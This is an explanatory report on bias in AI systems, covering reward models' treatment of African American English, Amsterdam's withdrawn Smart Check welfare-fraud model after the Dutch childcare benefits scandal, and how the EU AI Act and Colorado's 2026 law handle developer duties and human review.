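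The evidence that reward models penalize the dialect itself is also mixed. All 17 models scored standard English texts higher than the software's translations into African American English. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The software's translations can sound unnatural, which may explain part of the penalty. But most of the human-written texts were tweets, which are very different from the chatbot replies that reward models normally score.

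In a 2026 study, Elle tested ten newer reward models by pairing the same correct answer with a problem written in each dialect. Eight had a statistically significant preference, but on average the models favoured standard English for programming problems and African American English for logic and planning. These differences were small and may not affect a language model's replies. In the formula for the new probabilities, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) grows by the same factor. Mire and colleagues' comparisons between two replies to the same prompt are better evidence of what a language model would learn.

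These studies don't show how much of the bias came from the raters. Mire and colleagues note that developers publish little about who their annotators are. They also cite research on hate speech in which annotators' attitudes influenced what they labelled offensive, and people who don't speak African American English often perceive it as obscene. Raters could have brought the same attitudes to chatbot replies, but nobody in these studies observed the raters at work.

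Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of its values come from that model rather than from the raters or their instructions. Christian and colleagues showed this by having ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Google's Gemma models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and "freedom".

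The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical ratings. The difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The study did not test dialect, and a preference for love over freedom is not discrimination. But if it takes that many ratings to change a preference visible in a single word, ratings that never compare dialects seem unlikely to remove a prejudice against one.

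Ratings also seem to have corrected some stereotypes more than others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that five leading reward models tended to score a sentence higher if it went against a stereotype about race or religion, but lower if it went against one about gender or occupation. These opposing preferences could cancel out, so a model could be biased in every category and still have an average bias close to zero. Across 24 models, those with better scores on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial stereotypes, but not gender ones. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this.

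### Training on matched pairs

If ratings miss the dialect gap because nobody compares the two prompts, developers could make that comparison part of the training. They would write each prompt in both dialects, collect the model's answers to both, and penalise any difference that the content doesn't justify. Kondapally and colleagues measure the difference for one trait as

gap = average of |score for the standard version − score for the African American version|

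divided by a constant so that traits are comparable. The absolute value matters because a model that rates half the dialect speakers too high and half too low would otherwise appear fair.

The researchers then tried to remove the gap by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,600 matched pairs of tweets. For each pair, they trained the model to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard English version. When they tested the model on tweets one at a time, the effect of dialect shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for the others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model rated both versions together, the effect shrank for four traits and grew for eight, although most of these changes were small.

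This result is disappointing for a method aimed directly at the problem. But the experiment used one small model and a small training set, and the labels came from the model instead of human raters. Training with many more pairs, or with people judging both answers together, might work better. The reversal in Törnberg's name experiment gives some reason for optimism. If developers' training caused it, then feedback can eliminate a specific disparity once people look for it, and can even overcorrect.

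*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports more success with a method that doesn't retrain the model. The researchers ran 7,000 matched pairs through each of six models and recorded the average difference in internal activity between the two dialects. They then added a multiple of that difference to four of each model's layers whenever it produced text. On pairs held back for testing, this improved the match between the models' continuations and the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did. The alternatives included changing the prompt and retraining on examples. However, the method changed which dialect the models were more likely to continue in, and it doesn't follow that they would judge speakers of African American English more fairly.

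Matched pairs also leave some decisions to the people who design them. If a model rates one version of an application 7 out of 10 and the other 5, the designers can see the gap but must decide what the correct score is. Kondapally and colleagues chose the standard English score because the models were less negative about those texts. That is sensible, but it makes standard English the reference for the other dialect. Designers also have to know which dialects to test. A developer who trained only on African American English could easily miss a bias against Bavarian.

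An employer could run such a test without access to the model's training. The employer would take a sample of real applications, pay speakers of both dialects to write matched versions, and submit each version to the model, first on its own and then alongside other applications. A recruiter who uses the model day to day sees only the version each applicant sent.

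## Dutch welfare fraud models, and Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

Training a language model on matched pairs of tweets narrowed some of its dialect gaps but widened others. Amsterdam got a similar result when it tried to remove the bias from a model that screened welfare applications. The city took unusual care with the model because the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021, had involved a risk model used by the national tax authority.

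### How the tax authority chose which families to check

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family may have to repay some of it. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began using a model to estimate how likely each application was to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system, relying largely on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

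The model's developers compared past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct with ones it had classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, which added up to a risk score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and passed the highest-scoring ones to an official. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality.

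The officials who reviewed these applications received no information about why the score was high. They could not tell whether it came from an implausible childcare bill or from the applicant's nationality, so they could not discount nationality. Their review also came too late to prevent some of the harm, because the tax authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family.

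### What the rules added

After the model flagged a family as suspicious, laws and policies determined what happened next. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the family's own contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid the family and stop future benefits.

Officials could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however small. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered at least as much money as it cost, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

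Removing citizenship from the model would have changed which families the officials examined, but a family with a missing signature would still have faced the same debt. The rules also affected low-income families more, because they received larger benefits and so had more to repay. Amnesty notes that these families more often belonged to ethnic minorities.

Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, roughly 98% of whom had not been part of the alert. These officials seem unlikely to have corrected the model's use of citizenship even if they had known about it.

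Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amnesty does not blame the model for all of this. After the scandal, parliament told the government in a January 2021 motion to clean up polluted data, risk models and the use of nationality in all public bodies, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023), a report by members of the lower house.

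The extent of the discrimination is still in dispute. In *Onderzoek*, van Arendonk (2026) reports that a study of 1,400 benefits service files found no discrimination against families of Turkish or Moroccan background. But these families faced extra checks more often, and the study could not fully explain why. A biased selection method would produce that pattern, so the finding does not rule one out.

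### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Normally, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to make this first selection, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

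Most of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The Pulitzer Center carries their main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the data analysis. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

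Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation, so the model could inherit any prejudice in it. The sample was also very different from ordinary applicants. More than half of its cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

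The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and reduce the number of variables. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

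Unlike the tax authority, Amsterdam chose a type of model that shows how each feature contributes to a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city also prepared instructions and training to reduce automation bias.

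### Bias in the first version

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
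| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure of fairness in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

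In the last row, however, Dutch applicants fare worse. The percentages imply that investigators thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. When these rates differ, equalising one measure generally makes another unequal, so the city had to decide which inequality mattered most. It also had to rely on the investigators' judgement of who deserved investigation.

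The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The model was trained on the city's own investigations, yet its bias was the reverse of the caseworkers'. Caseworkers may have sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, and the model would have learned that similar applicants were safe. Lighthouse Reports did not test this explanation. If it is right, human bias in choosing whom to investigate can produce a model with the opposite bias.

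### How reweighting works

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some records count more than others during training. No label changes. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for a record's weight, which Kamiran and Calders introduced:

weight = (share of records in the group × share of records with the label) / share of records with both

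The top line is the share that would have both the group and the label if the two were unrelated. Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, half of which found a problem.

| Records | Number | Number if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Western, no problem | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
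| Non-Western, no problem | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

In the original records, investigators found a problem in 42% of Western cases and 63% of non-Western ones. After weighting, the figure is 50% for both. The learning procedure multiplies the penalty for each wrong answer by the record's weight, so a mistake about a non-Western applicant with no problem now carries the largest penalty. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights for the same four groups of records.

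If the model used nationality as a feature, these weights would multiply the odds it gives by about 0.6 for non-Western applicants and 1.4 for Western ones. Smart Check flagged applicants for investigation if they scored above 0.56. A non-Western applicant who used to score 0.60 would score 0.47 and no longer be flagged. A Western applicant who used to score 0.50 would score 0.58 and be flagged.

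Whether this is a correction depends on why the original rates differed. If investigators had unfairly found fault with non-Western applicants, the weights would offset some of that bias. But if the labels were accurate, the weights would teach the model something false. The formula gives the same weights in both cases, because it uses only the counts.

Ionescu and colleagues measured the effects of reweighting accurate labels in 3,000 simulations of medical risk. In one scenario, a minority group made up 20% of the population and had a truly higher rate of illness, 13.5% compared with 10%. Reweighting halved the gap in how often the model flagged the two groups, partly because the model missed more sick people in the minority (36.8%, up from 30.7%). Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so someone who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. In a fraud check,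 being missed does not harm the applicant, so the burden would fall on the majority, which the model flags slightly more often after reweighting.

Smart Check did not use nationality, so the weights could affect the model only through features that differed between nationalities. Anyone with those features, whatever their nationality, may therefore see their score change. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections have less predictable effects on groups when the model does not use the attribute being corrected for.

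At first, reweighting seemed to work in Amsterdam. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. But the bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew considerably. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened, but the city did not know this because it had not checked for bias against parents.

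Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, in a pilot that ran from June to August, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs.

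The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

The excess of flags is the easier problem to explain. The model had learned from cases in which about half the people deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. If only 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and the model's scores were otherwise reliable, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a true probability of only about 9%:

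odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias, for which Lighthouse Reports has no clear explanation.

Chance may explain part of the gap between men and women. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women equally. The real numbers may have been different, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error.

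The definition of a wrongful flag could also have contributed, because a flag counted as wrong if an investigator found that the application did not deserve investigation. If investigators were more willing to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against Dutch people. The same problem could also have affected the test of the caseworkers, which found bias against Dutch people too. A review of a separate sample of files by people who did not know the applicants' nationality would have helped to settle the question.

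The city ended the pilot because it could not rule out discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

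### What the reviewers could not see

The employees who checked flagged applications could clear people the model had wrongly flagged and spare them a full investigation. But they were poorly placed to notice the disparity between men and women. With a 22% difference, an employee who cleared 20 people would on average clear 11 women and nine men, a gap too small to make anyone suspect bias. The model's explanations would not have helped much either, because an explanation based on assets and addresses can look reasonable in every case.

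The city found the pattern by combining the investigators' verdicts and comparing error rates by group. The verdicts came from reviewing individual cases, but the city could use them to judge the model only through system-level oversight. That oversight also allowed the city to find the first version's bias before the model affected anyone, compare the model with the caseworkers, and withdraw it. The tax authority, by contrast, had not assessed the risk of discrimination before using its own model.

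Still, several forms of system-level oversight failed to stop Smart Check before the pilot. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved it. According to the register entry for the pilot, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. That was a reasonable summary of the tests at the time, but the live results contradicted it within months. If the city had stopped monitoring once the model passed its tests, it would have kept using a biased model that it believed it had repaired.

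The failure also complicates the case for fixing unfairness at its source. Optum's developers removed most of their tool's measured bias by changing its target, but they had a reasonably good measure of illness to use instead of cost. Amsterdam had no comparable replacement for its investigators' judgements. Reweighting changed how much each judgement counted but didn't establish which ones were wrong. Legal duties to examine training data for bias can make developers look for such problems, but don't provide them with correct labels.

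### Back to the caseworkers

When the city withdrew Smart Check, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. The city's test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process" and that this process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

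Amsterdam was probably still right to withdraw the model, given the evidence it had. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding problems and led to more investigations, so even an unbiased version would have burdened more people for little benefit. These results do not show that the caseworkers are fair, however, and their bias may have changed since the city measured it. Caseworkers are harder to test than a model, which records a score for every application. Without a deliberate effort to test them again, the city will not know whether it has replaced one disparity with another.

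Recent reports about UWV, a national benefits agency, suggest what such a test might find. Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft* quotes figures that the newspaper *AD* took from an internal study of fraud investigations. In one region, people whose surnames the study classed as non-Dutch made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per file as people with Dutch surnames. The figures don't show whether the two groups had committed similar offences. According to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026), UWV replied that the data and method were too weak to support conclusions, and that it was waiting for a broader study.

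Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026). A ban would prevent another Smart Check, but officials could still search for people by nationality, as they did with the Ghanaian applicants. A government that adopted the ban would also need to measure how its staff choose whom to investigate.

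Another option is to change what happens to the people a model selects. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Similarly, the national benefits service has used a model since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before the debt builds up. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and that the model had found most of them. A parent selected by mistake gets an unnecessary offer of help instead of a suspended payment. But in 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in the model, and discovered that staff who look for abuse of benefits could read the advisers' notes. A parent who accepted help could therefore still be investigated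 because of what they told their adviser.

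## What EU and Colorado law asks of reviewers and of developers

Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias, compared it with caseworkers and withdrew it, largely by its own choice. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will make some of these precautions compulsory. Colorado, by contrast, replaced a law aimed at discrimination by AI systems in 2026 with a narrower one that relies on notices and human review.

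EU and Colorado law both give different duties to the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". For recruitment software, the developer is usually a software company and the deployer is an employer.

### Which root causes the AI Act can reach

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits. Several articles are relevant to unfairness, and each covers a different part of the process.

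| Source of unfairness | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced labels, or groups missing from the training data | Examine the data for bias and take steps to correct it (Article 10) | Developer |
| A poorly chosen target | State what the data are supposed to measure (Article 10) | Developer |
| A feedback loop in a system that keeps learning | Eliminate or reduce the loop as far as possible (Article 15) | Developer |
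| A wrong result for one person | Make the system possible to understand and override (Article 14) | Developer |
| A reviewer without the skill or power to intervene | Assign trained people who have authority (Article 26) | Deployer |
| Unsuitable data entered during use | Check that the data are relevant and representative (Article 26) | Deployer, if it controls the data |

Article 10 most directly addresses the root causes in the training data. The developer must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also record where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what it assumed the data measured. Under such a rule, the developer of a health risk score like Optum's would have to record that it used spending as a proxy for illness. An auditor could then challenge that assumption.

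However, the article sets no numerical limit on disparity and doesn't choose between measures of fairness. A developer could follow a reasonable procedure and still get a biased result. Amsterdam's reweighting would probably have counted as an appropriate measure, since it evened out wrongful flags in tests, but the bias changed direction in the live pilot.

Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule would clearly cover a hiring model that retrains every week on recruiters' choices. If the developer instead freezes the model and trains a replacement each year, Article 15 applies less clearly, but the developer must still examine, under Article 10, whether outputs influence future inputs. Predictive policing software that forecasts only where crime will happen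 probably falls outside both articles, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses concerns assessments of individuals.

### What Article 14 expects of a reviewer

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

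Awareness may not achieve much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment read that their AI might lead them to discriminate, but rated it no less fair than the other AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on developers, because over-reliance depends partly on the reviewer's working conditions, which the developer doesn't control. They question how a regulator could enforce a duty of awareness, and propose technical standards that hold deployers responsible too and draw on research into how people use AI.

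Article 26 does give deployers some responsibility. They must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's rights, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities.

Under the EU AI Act, a reviewer's override could lead the developer to correct the model. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and Article 20 requires it to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. But the Act does not require employers to routinely send overrides to the developer, and no article requires reviewers to compare their decisions by group.

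Public bodies and some private organisations, including lenders, must also assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but ordinary private employers don't have to.

### The delay and the rules on sensitive data

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them. The agreed dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the agreement among the pressures that led Colorado to reconsider its own law.

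The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A private employer could therefore keep using an old CV tool well after 2027 without the developer ever having to examine its training data under Article 10.

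The 2026 amendments also address a practical obstacle to finding bias. Comparing results by ethnicity or disability requires that information about each person, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to restrict access to it, delete it afterwards, and show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.

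The European Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk list. It also proposed loosening "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on the stricter test. Including deployers makes sense because they often have data on outcomes that the developer never sees, such as the verdicts of Amsterdam's investigators. However, the permission does not require anyone to collect sensitive data.

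Sex is not one of these specially protected categories, so a company can compare results for men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. It would need the exception to check whether a tool was particularly unfair to women from one ethnic minority.

### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the law's purpose as protecting consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. The law never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that the replacement omits the old law's impact assessments, mandatory risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care.

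Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It covers a system only if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

Several of the systems in earlier cases would fall wholly or partly outside this law. Policing is not among the areas it covers. Hospitals in Colorado are exempt for most decisions about patients, so a hospital could use a score like Optum's without following the main requirements. The law covers public benefits but excludes fraud prevention, so a model like Smart Check might be exempt. The law also generally excludes tools that only summarise information for a person, without scoring or recommending anyone.

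Where the law applies, the deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The definition of that review requires the reviewer to be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result. The Dutch tax officials who received high-risk applications without any reasons would not have met this requirement.

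But the right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date in her file, but not the low score a biased model gave her. To change the score, she would have to ask for a review and hope the reviewer disagreed with it.

### The presumption that a visible score mattered

The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November presume that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during that decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). This makes it harder for an employer to argue that a recruiter made the decision and the score had little to do with it.

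One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hired the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut the presumption.

Staney lists the kinds of evidence that count:

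- The decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the AI's output.
- They had the time reasonably needed to do so.
- They had the authority and the expertise to reach their own view.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The last item is a change from the first draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that under the August version, the presumption applied only if the outcome was consistent with the output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that a decision can match a score without being caused by it. That is true, since a good candidate may impress the recruiter and also score well. But the recruiter usually can't prove how she would have decided without the score, and the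 employer can document the review more easily than the applicant can.

An employer that rebuts the presumption shows that the system did not materially influence the decision, so the new law's requirements don't apply to that decision. An employer with careful recruiters may therefore not owe rejected candidates an explanation or a second review. But rebutting the presumption doesn't show that the decision was fair, because the evidence required would be much the same whether the recruiters used their independence to correct the model's bias or to add their own.

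California's rules, which start on the same day, give even more weight to a reviewer's presence. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person understands its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. In Colorado, the employer has to produce evidence that the score did not matter.

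The timing of enforcement in Colorado is uncertain. Staney describes the state's rules as adopted but not yet final, and reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes the order as a response to the challenge to the 2024 law, so its effect on the new law is unclear.

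Enforcement may also be light at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the state plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time.

### A duty to disclose only what the developer knows

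Colorado requires developers to give deployers information about their systems, including intended uses, instructions for human review and the categories of data used in training. Developers must also disclose "known limitations" and known risks.

A developer can satisfy the rule on training data by describing the data as "CVs and past hiring decisions". The law does not require it to test whether those decisions were prejudiced, correct them, or choose a better target for the model to predict. The developer must tell its customers about any bias it finds, but it may have no known bias to disclose if it has never compared the model's results for men and women. Taken alone, the disclosure rule therefore gives developers a reason not to test.

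Existing discrimination law gives a developer that expects lawsuits good reason to test its model, even though Colorado's new law doesn't require it to. The Colorado General Assembly confirmed that both developers and deployers can be liable for unlawful discrimination when a covered system materially influences a decision, with each responsible for its share of the fault. Complying with the new law is not a defence. A developer also generally can't use a contract to make the employer pay for the developer's own part in the discrimination.

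Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review requirements. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act, but the state can skip this period for knowing or repeated violations.

### One CV-ranking tool under both laws

A hypothetical hiring tool learned from employers' past shortlists, in which recruiters had undervalued women's CVs. An employer uses it to rank 200 women and 200 men applying for a job. In each group, 60 people are qualified. A recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, which belong to 18 women and 32 men, all qualified. The selection rates are therefore 9% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.56.

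Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the developer should examine the old shortlists for bias before selling the tool. Testing the model on more of the same shortlists would not reveal the prejudice in them, so the developer would need to ask how recruiters had produced them, and perhaps pay several assessors to judge a sample of CVs without names. If the developer found the bias, it would have to take measures against it. A successful repair would help every employer that used the tool.

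If the developer missed the bias, the recruiter could still override the ranking. But she reads only the top 50 CVs, and 42 qualified women are among the 350 ranked lower. The employer could discover the disparity by comparing men's and women's selection rates, then suspend the tool and alert the developer. However, its general duty to monitor doesn't explicitly require that comparison.

In Colorado, the presumption applies because the recruiter saw the ranking. The employer may be able to rebut it for the 50 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read. It has no evidence to rebut it for the other 350, because nobody considered anything about them except their rank. Those 350 should receive an explanation and can ask for a human review. Staney reports that the employer must confirm such a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist in the review.

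Suppose one in ten rejected applicants asks for a review, with qualified and unqualified people equally likely to ask, and the reviewer recognises every qualified applicant. About four women and three men would join the shortlist, bringing it to 22 women and 35 men. The ratio would rise from 0.56 to 0.63, but the shortlist would still be missing 38 qualified women. By day 45 the employer may have filled the job. The ratio for the next vacancy would start at 0.56 again.

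| | AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer examine the old shortlists for bias? | Yes | No |
| Must anyone compare selection rates for women and men? | Not explicitly, though Article 10 is hard to satisfy without a similar test | No |
| What can a rejected woman ask for? | An explanation of the tool's role in the decision | Correction of inaccurate data and a human review |
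| What could force a repair? | Regulators, who can require changes or withdrawal | Mainly discrimination lawsuits under existing law |

EU data protection law separately gives people some rights to human intervention when a significant decision is fully automated, which might help the applicants whose CVs nobody read. Colorado's new law gives them a clearer route to human review, but the AI Act is more likely to make that review unnecessary.

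A lawsuit in Colorado could also lead the developer to repair the tool, but a rejected woman learns only about her own case, not the other 181. The explanation she receives does not have to include the selection rates for women and men, which would be her best evidence. In New York City, she could at least see from the published audit summary whether the tool had produced a gap between those rates elsewhere.

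### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks policymakers have put too much faith in human review. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others stress that officials remain free to disagree with the machine, or require their involvement to be "meaningful", for example through training or explanations of the output.

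Green argues that the evidence does not support these policies' shared assumption that people can provide the oversight required of them. Reviewers often follow bad advice, and when they override advice, they may make decisions less accurate or less fair. Explanations and training have not reliably solved these problems. A rule against solely automated decisions is especially weak, because an agency can satisfy it by adding an official who approves nearly everything.

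The second part of the argument is that human oversight that exists mainly on paper makes a flawed system easier to adopt, which is worse than failing to repair it. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can cite the reviewer as a reason to allow it, and critics then find it harder to object to the algorithm itself. If something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the official who handled the case instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

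Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision, and give evidence that any planned human review would work. Second, it would have to open this justification to public review and get it approved through a democratic process before adopting the system. The agency would therefore have to prove its case in advance, whereas at present critics often have to prove harm afterwards.

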